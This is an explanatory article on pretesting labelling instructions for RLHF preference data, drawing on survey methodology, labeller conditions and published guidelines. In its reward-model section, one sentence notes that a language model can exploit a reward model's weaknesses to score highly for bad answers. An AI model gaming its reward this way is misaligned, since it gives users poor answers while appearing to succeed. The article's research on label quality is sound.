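# Pilot-testing rater instructions before collecting human preference labels at scale

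## Preference labels, reward models and survey pretesting

Preference labelling collects human judgements to train AI models. A person reads a prompt (the request a user typed) and two answers written by language models, then marks the better one. That mark is a preference label. Developers collect these labels in bulk, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers, whom many papers call raters or annotators, work from written instructions, which include definitions of words such as "helpful", rules for awkward cases, examples, and the wording on the screen.

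Instructions can fail without anybody noticing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which applies survey and behavioural research to RLHF, gives the example of the word "helpful". One labeller takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Survey researchers know this problem well and address it by pretesting. Before they send a question to thousands of respondents, they try it on a few people, find out what those people took it to mean, and rewrite it. Whether pretesting would improve labelling instructions much is still a fairly open question.

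### From two answers to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), an introduction to the method for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The labeller chose the second answer. Ramaphosa was the right name, but the second answer was also longer and more cautious. Because the label records only the choice and not the reasons for it, a labeller who simply liked longer answers would have given the same label.

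Labellers often answer on a finer scale than A or B. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so it rules out ties. In that work and others, the developers reduced the answers to a two-way choice before training on them. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer need only be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Developers ask for comparisons anyway because people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer themselves.

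A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a score, r. To tie scores to labels, developers mostly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose answer A scores 2.1 and answer B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is 0.75, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A three times out of four. Scores of 12.1 and 11.0 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference, so a reward score has no meaning without another score to compare it to.

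Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the known labels and looking for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of each choice, averaged over all pairs. If many labellers saw the pair above and three quarters of them chose A, the best-fitting difference in scores would be the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Real datasets rarely have many labels on one pair, so the model has to generalise from pair to pair. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Features that tend to occur in chosen answers raise the score, whether labellers chose those answers after careful thought or because they misread a rule.

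The formula is an assumption about how people choose. Lambert, in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, a lecture from the course that accompanies the textbook, treats it as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use. Once developers have a reward model, they train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. They add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses and get high scores for bad answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, still need the comparisons but fit the language model to them directly, without a separate reward model.

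### Human labels beside AI feedback and rubrics

AI models can now make those comparisons too. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, estimates that a human preference costs one to ten dollars or more per prompt, while an AI model's costs less than a cent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists cost first among the reasons for the shift to AI labels, and adds that people struggle to evaluate the work of systems that outperform them. The first system to use AI feedback in this way combined both sources, taking its harmlessness labels from a model and its helpfulness labels from people.

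The other alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt that a model uses to mark each answer. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit on the ancient world. The rubric has hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and softer principles, such as language that stimulates curiosity. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares the two approaches, describes rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically. It also cites a 2025 result in which training on rubrics produced better instruction-following than training on a preference-based reward model. Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches, using rubrics to generate artificial preference data and deriving rubrics from preference comparisons.

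Human labels are less dominant than they were, but companies still collect them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that the major companies employ teams of full-time annotators to label preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, lists "preference selection" first among the jobs that workers on data platforms do for the company, ahead of safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether preference data will matter less in future and argue that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. According to Lambert, leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive moat. Nobody outside those companies knows what share of their preference data comes from humans.

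Lambert reports that some recent studies found the best mixture sends the hard items to people and most of the rest to a model. If laboratories do the same, human labelling is becoming concentrated on the items where clear instructions matter most. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but nearly unbiased, while AI labels are consistent but contain systematic errors. Human labels are nearly unbiased only if labellers' mistakes are unrelated to each other. If most labellers misread an instruction in the same way, their labels become biased too.

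### How survey researchers test a question

*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) summarises for machine-learning researchers the standard account in survey methodology of where such misreadings come from. A respondent goes through up to four steps: comprehending the question, retrieving relevant information from memory, forming a judgement (which the paper calls integration), and mapping the result onto the response options.

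One of their example questions is "when was the last time you visited a health care professional?" At the comprehension step, the respondent has to decide whether a pharmacist is a health care professional and whether a video call is a visit. At the retrieval step, they try to remember their visits, and will have forgotten some. At the judgement step, they work out an answer from what they remember, such as that the last visit was before the summer holiday, so perhaps seven months ago. At the mapping step, they match "perhaps seven months" to one of the answer options, but no option may fit, or they may shade the answer to keep something private. Respondents can also return to an earlier step, because a list of options that mentions dentists can change what someone thinks the question meant.

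Answering survey questions carefully takes effort, and many respondents take shortcuts and settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. They might pick the first reasonable option or recall only the most recent event. Eye-tracking studies show that people do not read every option in select-all-that-apply questions, and shortcuts become more common as a questionnaire gets longer. Respondents also tend to skip instructions and leave definitions unopened, especially when they believe they already understand the term. This is a problem for labelling instructions, because a labeller who feels sure of what "helpful" means is probably the least likely to look up the definition.

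Pretesting tries to catch these problems in two ways. One is the cognitive interview, in which a person answers a draft question and reports how they understood it and arrived at their answer. The interviewer asks follow-up questions, known as probes. Even a handful of interviews is useful, because the aim is to find out what can go wrong and why. Eckman and colleagues describe survey teams spending weeks or months drafting, testing and revising, until most of the population would understand the wording in a similar way.

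The team then pilots the survey with a small group under real conditions and measures response rates, the share of "don't know" answers and completion times. These figures can show that a question is causing problems, but they seldom explain why, and some faults don't affect them at all. For example, a question that everyone misreads in the same way can still produce quick, complete and tidy data.

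Labelling has the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues propose consistency checks, such as giving a labeller the same item twice, but concede that a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every one. To find differences of interpretation, they suggest statistical comparisons between groups of labellers and cognitive interviews. This limitation of consistency checks seems to be the best argument for interviewing labellers, even though a pilot batch is easier to run and yields numbers.

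### The proposal to pretest labelling instructions

Eckman and Kreuter are survey methodologists, and their 2024 paper is the clearest early attempt to bring pretesting into machine learning. After describing cognitive interviews and small launches, they make a modest proposal: "Such testing could improve the instructions and prompts given to labelers." They offer no experiment to support it. They also say they know of no research on whether plain wording and a lower reading level would improve labels.

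Some evidence suggests that survey findings carry over to labelling. Kern and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned labellers to different versions of a screen for marking hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Labellers flagged more of both when the two judgements were on separate screens than when they shared one, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better on several measures. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) reports figures from the same line of work. Across five designs, the share of tweets marked as offensive ranged from 52 to 59 per cent and the share marked as hate speech from 27 to 34 per cent. The resulting models differed by two or three points in balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each class equal weight. The design of a labelling task can therefore affect both the labels and the model. However,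 the researchers found the better design by comparing finished versions on a large scale, and did not show that interviews or a small pilot would have identified it beforehand. Marking a tweet as hateful is also a different task from choosing between two answers.

Those figures come from a short course that the three gave on 12 May 2026 at the conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of American pollsters. One slide listed what the machine-learning pipeline still lacks in comparison with surveys:

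- standardised frameworks for data quality
- pretesting protocols for labelling instruments
- collection of process data, such as the time a labeller spends on each item
- transparent reporting of how the data came about
- documentation of how labellers were selected

On the second point, they advised piloting with a few annotators first. They contrasted this with common practice, in which labellers receive a PDF of instructions with no chance to ask questions, start production labelling immediately, and have their work checked after the data are collected.

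The list reflects the judgement of three specialists, not a count of what companies do. Companies publish very little about how they collect preference data, so some may pretest carefully without reporting it. According to the 2024 paper, practitioners may know more about survey research than their publications suggest. Lambert describes something close to a pilot in commercial contracts. Buyer and vendor agree on a detailed instruction document, the vendor delivers labels weekly over perhaps six weeks, and they use the first weeks for calibration. Teams expect to discard a larger share of those early batches. Finding unclear rules this way is expensive, since even a contract that Lambert counts as small costs around half a million dollars.

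The case for pretesting thus rests on analogy more than on trials. One open question is whether piloting instructions reduces label noise, the part of the labels that does not reflect the judgement developers meant to collect. Random error differs from labeller to labeller and tends to cancel when developers combine several labels. Shared error does not cancel, and it is the kind a good interview has the best chance of exposing. Some labels may also be non-attitudes, answers from people who hold no view, and clearer wording would not obviously help with those. Another open question is what changes when the respondent is a labeller. Survey methodologists developed pretesting for people who answer a questionnaire once, mostly about themselves, whereas a labeller is paid to answer the same question repeatedly about machine-written text.

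## How preference labelling differs from answering a survey

A survey organisation picks its respondents, often at random, and then has to persuade them to take part through appeals to public service, small gifts and reminders. Labellers apply for the job, and a company screens them, gives them some training, pays them, and can stop sending them work. These differences determine which pretesting practices suit labellers.

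### Hired labellers and sampled respondents

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a mixed workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who label on the side. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) interviews Posada, a Yale researcher whose book follows Venezuelans who took up data work during their country's economic collapse. Posada argues that gig-style terms are now reaching doctors and lawyers too.

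Pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a running count by the job board AITraining.jobs, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. Actual earnings can be much lower. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the organisation TechEquity, found a median of $15 an hour. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid when no tasks were available. The union has a stake in the result and the respondents did many kinds of data work, so these figures are only a rough guide to preference labelling.

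For instruction writers, the time limits probably matter more than the pay. More than half of the workers in that survey who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of all respondents regularly got tasks they lacked the training for. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, gives a first-hand account of a job that included reviewing AI output. Every task had a timer, and the system calculated performance from the times and reassigned a task when its time ran out. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises a Guardian investigation of Google's contract raters, mentions one who felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems but does not directly affect its models. A timed labeller has a good reason not to reopen a long instruction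 document, and a pretest without the timer would not reveal this problem.

Training can also be hurried. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the data company Mercor, follows a writer it calls Katya. An AI interviewer screened her, and she agreed to a background check and monitoring software. Managers cancelled her first project within days. She then signed up to grade chatbot conversations on criteria such as tone and following instructions, and the introductory video call began 45 minutes later, at 6:30 on a Sunday evening.

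Instructions also change during labelling. Eckman and colleagues, in their 2026 course, count this as good practice, along with testing labellers on items with known answers before they start. A survey team would hesitate to reword a question halfway through because the old and new answers would no longer be comparable. Preference labels have the same problem, since labels from different weeks may follow different rules. Unless somebody records which version of the instructions applied to each label, the reward model learns from them all as if the rules had never changed.

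Some labellers hand the work to a chatbot. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for this. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) describes internal rules that prohibit ChatGPT, Grammarly and even AI detectors. If a labeller pastes both answers into a chatbot, the label depends on how the chatbot interprets the instructions, and interviewing people will not uncover the chatbot's mistakes. Nobody outside the companies knows how common this is.

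Labellers choose the work, so their judgements may also differ from the public's. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who would be keener than most to label possible violations and would also see more of them. Among the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 22 per cent were Filipino and 22 per cent Bangladeshi. Survey researchers correct such imbalances by giving under-represented groups more weight. According to the 2026 course, machine-learning teams typically don't. Even with weighting, the three or so labellers who judge each item could hardly represent a population.

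A labelling team should pretest its instructions on the people who will do the labelling, at their usual pay and with their usual time limits, whereas a survey team pretests its questions on people who resemble the population being studied. Colleagues who helped write the rules are a poor substitute because they already know what the rules mean.

### Repeated judgements about an object

Labellers judge a text in front of them, so memory matters less than in a survey and careful reading matters more. An expert can read the same text and sometimes establish that a label is wrong, which a survey team can seldom do with a respondent's account of their own life. Preference questions fall between these two cases, because everyone can read the text but the question often asks for an opinion about it. Opinion questions are especially sensitive to context, because people often have no settled view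 and form one when asked.

Labellers' answers can change as they repeat the task. In a 2024 experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite, labellers flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive the later the tweets appeared, though the design couldn't show why. Survey researchers also describe respondents who start answering "no" after noticing that "yes" leads to follow-up questions. A labeller who has to write a justification for "much better" but not for "slightly better" has hundreds of chances to learn to avoid the extra work in the same way. A ten-item pretest can catch labellers misreading the instructions at the start, but not a habit that develops over five hundred items.

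The data also serve a different purpose. A survey estimates a figure for a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance. If 2 per cent of respondents misunderstand the question, the estimate moves by at most two percentage points. Preference labels teach a model to predict choices on pairs that nobody has labelled. A badly worded rule that applies to only 2 per cent of the items, such as those about medication, could teach the model the wrong behaviour on nearly every medication question. Survey samples include rare groups in proportion to their size, whereas machine-learning teams oversample rare cases so that the model sees enough examples. A pretest of labelling instructions should probably oversample rare and awkward items too.

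### Labellers' own preferences and developers' rules

Whether a label is correct depends on what the developer wanted to know. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. In descriptive annotation, the developer asks labellers for their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, the developer asks them to set those views aside and apply one standard, written into the instructions. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the aim unstated, because the resulting data neither capture the range of opinion nor consistently reflect one standard.

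Suppose a labeller compares two answers about back pain, one short and one long and thorough. She likes brevity and picks the short one. If the developer asked which answer she would rather receive, her label is correct, and so is that of a colleague who prefers the long one and picks it. If the instructions put completeness ahead of brevity, her label is wrong, even though it reflects her real preference. If she misread the screen and thought she was supposed to mark the answer that needs more work, her label is wrong under either set of instructions, because it reflects neither her preference nor the developer's rule.

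Finding misunderstandings is useful whatever the developer wants. Differences in taste between labellers are a problem only when the developer wants everyone to apply the same rule. Even then, the labellers may not be at fault. If the instructions don't mention length, for example, labellers have to use their own taste, and the developer should add guidance on length.

Röttger and colleagues ran a small experiment on the two aims. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same decision as the second group but had only a short definition. Average agreement was 73.9 per cent in the personal-view group, 93.7 per cent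 with the detailed guidelines and 72.5 per cent in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively.

The control group's result is the most relevant to preference labelling. Those labellers knew they were supposed to apply criteria, but they had so little guidance that they disagreed about as much as people giving their personal views, and on much the same posts. Labellers who are asked which answer is "more helpful" and given a two-line definition may well report their personal taste too, whatever the developer intended. However, the control group's task was simpler than comparing two answers. Detailed guidelines can also lead twenty people to make the same mistake.

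When labellers disagree under a prescriptive aim, either someone misapplied the instructions or the instructions were inadequate, and the developer should find out which. Under a descriptive aim, the disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone. Mapping the range of opinion also takes a lot of people. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity judgements from 641 people on just 15 examples. Even prescriptive labels are hard to interpret afterwards because, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, labellers usually don't record which guideline they relied on.

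### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Asking people for their own preferences only works if they have some. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that labellers always do. They start from a 1964 study by Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated the same political question months later. They sort preference labels into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from somebody who has no view and answers because the task demands it. It carries no information about values, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
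- A constructed preference is a judgement that the labeller puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the wording, so developers should improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously.
- A measurement artefact results from a failure of the task, as when a labeller is confused about what to do or hasn't read the answer. Developers should fix the task or screen the labellers.
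- A genuine preference reflects the labeller's values or tastes, even if these are still loosely formed. It is the most suitable for training.

They then looked for unstable judgements in two public datasets. Raters scored models' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers took pairs of similar items that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

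Both figures need some care. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had both an identical prompt and an identical answer, so some of the score gaps in the other 71 may reflect real differences. The PRISM rate rises to about 55 per cent in a wider pool of nearly 44,000 pairs, but that pool seems to include different answers to the same prompt, which a person has good reason to score differently. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. Roughly 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from people who gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, which was correct by the researchers' own criteria.

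The three PluriHarms pairs that differed only in wording are better evidence. In 16.7 per cent of observations, the harm scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM also contains 44 cases in which one person gave identical answers from the same model scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases (57 per cent) as non-attitudes, 14 (32 per cent) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

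The researchers classified only labels that had already proved inconsistent, so the 57 per cent figure does not mean that most preference labels are non-attitudes. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could hold a stable view on the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes largely on that basis, although a careless click would have looked the same.

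Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that this noise skews scores in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. Leaving out the less consistent labellers flipped the majority's harmful-or-not verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. If inconsistent labellers are also more lenient, averaging will not remove their effect.

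Their measure of consistency is questionable, however. They compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Somebody who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent. The researchers also simulated majority votes with five labellers per prompt. Drawing labellers only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes may therefore be due to chance in small groups.

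Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections. They argue that inattention does not fully explain inconsistent labels, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. They also doubt that a more elaborate statistical model, with a separate error rate for each labeller, would solve the problem. Answers with no preference behind them need different treatment from answers that depend on wording, and a single noise model would blur the two. Collecting more labels would not solve it either, they argue, because only random errors average out. To limit the cost, they suggest checking a small subset of items, and estimate that repeating 5 per cent of items would add about 5 per cent to the budget.

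The researchers concede more to the objection that nobody knows how common these problems are in practice or whether they make models worse. They have not shown that filtering out inconsistent labellers produces a better reward model. Both datasets also consist of scores, and they accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, on which people are more likely to have a stable view.

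Leaving out items about which nobody has a preference, such as greetings, is probably more effective than letting labellers say that they don't know. Eckman and colleagues report that when an experiment offered half its labellers a "don't know" option, fewer than 3 per cent chose it. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend leaving such items out of the dataset.

A labeller who consistently misreads a criterion will pass every repeat check, and the misreading can look like a difference in taste. Suppose ten labellers compare an informative answer with a comforting one. Six take "helpful" to mean informative, and four take it to mean comforting. All ten would choose the same answer again a month later, so all ten pass. Of the 45 possible pairs of labellers, 21 agree, or 47 per cent, just as they would if the split were a real difference in taste. The developer might respond to a real difference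 in taste by training the model to serve both groups, but needs to rewrite the instructions if the labellers have only understood the word differently.

To find out which it is, the developer has to ask the labellers what they took "helpful" to mean. The most thorough design Ghafouri and colleagues propose includes cognitive interviews with 10 to 20 labellers.

### Which pretesting practices carry over

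The verdicts in this table are mostly inferences from the differences described above.

| Survey practice | For labelling instructions | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about how people understood the question | Transfers | Can reveal consistent misreadings that repeat checks miss |
| Plain wording, with definitions on screen | Transfers | Labellers on a timer have little time to look things up |
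| Random order of items | Transfers | Judgements can drift during a session |
| Pilot under real conditions | Needs changing | Keep the usual pay and time limits, and add rare and awkward items |
| Fixed wording once collection starts | Needs changing | Rules will change, so record which version each label followed |
| Sampling and weighting to match a population | Needed only for labellers' own preferences | Under the developer's rules, applying them correctly matters more |
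| Response rates as a warning sign | Does not apply | Labellers are doing a paid job |
| Aids to memory | Does not apply | The text is in front of the labeller |

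## Drafting the instructions and reviewing them at the desk

Before writing any instructions, a developer has to decide what a label should measure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns chatbots that remember earlier conversations, measured people's own preferences. Participants picked the answer they would rather receive, and the instructions did not suggest that a more personalised answer was better. Even with this simple question, ten participants who repeated their comparisons three days later preferred the same answer in only 68 per cent of 75 cases. *PADMÉ* (2026) collected judgements of AI agents' conversations. Its labellers applied one named criterion to each pair and ignored everything else, so they could choose a conversation that failed at its task.

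Most general-purpose preference labelling falls between the two. Labellers weigh several criteria and give one verdict, so they need to know which criteria count and which take priority when they conflict.

### How published instructions rank the criteria

Developers seldom publish their instructions, and Lambert names those for InstructGPT as a popular published example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, defines three criteria. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, even if they worded the question badly. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead, so an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should correct the premise. A harmless answer doesn't harm people, property, the environment or institutions.

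OpenAI told the labellers who produced the training data to put helpfulness first, and those who judged the finished models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The excerpt in the paper comes from the final evaluation, so a team that copies it to collect training labels is using a ranking that OpenAI did not use for that purpose.

The excerpt also contains a rule for when helpfulness conflicts with truthfulness or harmlessness. Labellers could prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. They had to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" meant. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Their answer depended partly on their own taste, whereas the rest of the instructions set a common standard.

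*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes much longer instructions, for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia. Labellers ranked answers by overall helpfulness, correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language, in that order. Correctness includes truthfulness, and labellers had to weigh the impact of errors rather than count them. For example, if a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong ranks above one that names England and makes no other mistake. The ranking doesn't include harmlessness, because labellers flagged and skipped requests for unsafe content, along with requests for medical, legal or financial advice.

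| Instructions | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labels | First | Below helpfulness | Below helpfulness |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | Usually below the other two | Above helpfulness | Above helpfulness |
| Wang and colleagues | First, as an overall rating | Second, as part of correctness | Not ranked, since labellers skip unsafe requests |

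The HelpSteer3 ranking is partly circular. Labellers had to base the helpfulness rating, the first criterion, on all the others, so correctness counts once as part of helpfulness and again as the second criterion. The guidance on length is also contradictory. In one passage, labellers may choose by length if two answers are tied on every criterion ranked above it. In another, they should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers, which rules out choosing the longer one as the first passage allows.

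In another case, labellers read instructions that length should usually not directly affect their choice, but 31 per cent of their written reasons contained words about length or detail. Some of those words, such as "thorough", may have been about completeness.

Some newer instructions set stricter limits on how much style can count. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), labellers judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Other instructions specify how labellers should read. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had its 16 labellers list what the user needed, read both reports in full without comparing them, and then reread them side by side. The researchers wanted to stop labellers from choosing after skimming the first few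 paragraphs.

### A checklist and an invented draft

The following draft is invented, and later sections will return to it. A developer wants preference labels for a general-purpose chatbot and writes:

> Choose the answer that is more helpful, honest and harmless; if both are good, prefer the shorter.

In a desk review, someone checks the draft for a list of known faults before any labeller sees it. The survey findings in this table come from the 2024 summary by Eckman and colleagues.

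| Check | Survey finding | In the invented draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is every term unambiguous? | People answer well only if they know what to include and what to leave out | "Helpful", "honest" and "harmless" have no definitions |
| Are there two questions in one? | People consider options more carefully when they answer a separate question about each | Three criteria share one choice, with no ranking |
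| Are the definitions in plain view? | Respondents often ignore links and pop-up text | There are none yet, and they should go on the screen |
| Is the reading level low enough? | Questions should be readable at about age 13 (eighth grade) | Passes |
| Can people answer "no difference"? | Forcing an opinion can lower data quality, but an opt-out can also invite laziness | No such option |
| Do the examples go beyond obvious cases? | When examples show only common items, respondents leave out less common ones | There are no examples |

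In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), labellers saw one dimension at a time and gave a verdict on each. A reward model that outputs a single score needs a single verdict, so a developer who splits the question this way still has to rank the dimensions to combine the verdicts. However, the developer can change the ranking later without paying for new labels.

Published instructions break several of these rules. Eckman and colleagues point out that three questions on InstructGPT's labelling screen had extra information behind links or pop-ups. In *PADMÉ*, labellers had to click a button to see the policy that the agent had to follow, so a labeller who never clicked may not have noticed that an agent broke it. Wang and colleagues broke the rule on reading level when they described one criterion to workers in 77 countries and regions as how "lucid, cogent, and self-consistent"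 an answer is.

Researchers disagree most about the "no difference" option. Wang and colleagues did not offer one. When labellers split over which of a pair was slightly better, the average could round to zero, and the team left those pairs out of reward-model training. *PADMÉ* also forced a choice but let labellers rate their confidence at zero. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, gives some reason to be wary of ties. One person never used the tie option, and another used it for about a quarter of pairs. People who used it more also agreed less with the group, though that may simply be because the majority chose a side.

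Giving labellers a rule for when to mark a tie seems better than leaving the option out. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, labellers could mark a tie only if neither answer had a stable advantage that they could explain. Feeling unsure was not enough, and there was a separate flag for faulty items. The separation matters because a tie is information about the two answers, whereas "I can't judge this" may be a sign of a bad item or the wrong labeller. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* combines two different judgements in its fourth option, "Both bad / cannot judge". Uncertainty flags can also be useful. In one study that Eckman and colleagues cite, labellers marked "uncertain" more often for some genres of text, and the model also did poorly on those genres.

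Of the items on the checklist, examples have the best evidence from labelling. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for which paid workers had written test questions after reading a few samples. On average, 73 per cent of the samples in a set of instructions shared one wording pattern, and so did about 61 per cent of the questions that workers then wrote. In one dataset about the duration of events, every sample contained "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the resulting questions. Such patterns were much less common in two datasets for which some workers had seen no samples.

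Comparing answers is a different task from writing questions, so the effect may not be the same size, but the risk probably remains. If the better answer is also the longer one in all four examples, labellers may learn to favour longer answers. The developer should choose examples in which the better answer is sometimes short, sometimes long, and sometimes the less polished one.

### The weaknesses that researchers found in 77 per cent of guidelines

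The most systematic desk review so far covers guidelines for evaluating machine-written text, a task closely related to preference labelling. For *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) searched 3,233 papers from three language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2022. Of the 677 that involved human evaluation, only 202 had released guidelines. Four trained students checked the resulting 227 documents for faults, with two reading each document and a third settling disagreements. They found at least one weakness in 175 documents (77 per cent).

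Ruan and colleagues sorted the faults into eight types. They illustrated most of them with a made-up guideline for ranking four summaries of film reviews, one written by a person and three by machines:

- **Ethical issues:** nothing shows whether the reviewers consented or stayed anonymous.
- **Unconscious bias:** labellers see the human summary first and know that a person wrote it.
- **Ambiguous definition:** labellers can't tell whether to judge all four summaries against the reviews, or the three machine summaries against the human one.
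- **Unclear rating:** "relevance" and "coherence" come without explanations.
- **Edge cases:** there is no rule for two equally good summaries.
- **Prior knowledge:** labellers have to use a specialist tool that nobody explains.
- **Inflexible instructions:** labellers must score each sentence and add up the scores, which makes little sense for coherence.
- **Others:** anything else, such as a guideline that breaks off unfinished.

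The most common faults were ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings. Under one real guideline with both faults, labellers had to pick whichever of two image captions was more "descriptive and/or figurative", which leaves open what to do when one is more descriptive and the other more figurative. The invented draft has the same problem, with three criteria instead of two. It also gives no rule for two bad answers, an edge case that the survey checklist doesn't cover.

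The 77 per cent figure measures faults in the guideline documents. Ruan and colleagues did not test whether labellers with a faulty guideline made more mistakes, and some research teams may have explained the missing parts in person. The figure also excludes papers that released no guidelines. Still, researchers who thought their guidelines fit to publish usually left something out, which is a good reason to have someone other than the author review them.

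### Language models as reviewers and trial readers

That reviewer could be a language model. Ruan and colleagues asked several models to name the faults in each guideline and measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if most of the faults a model reports are real and it finds most of the real ones. Their best method, which gave an OpenAI model some worked examples and had it reason step by step, scored 0.58 overall and 0.54 on guidelines written by people. It cost about two cents per guideline. Those models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model would find. The team also had a model write 239 guidelines, and more than half had faults too.

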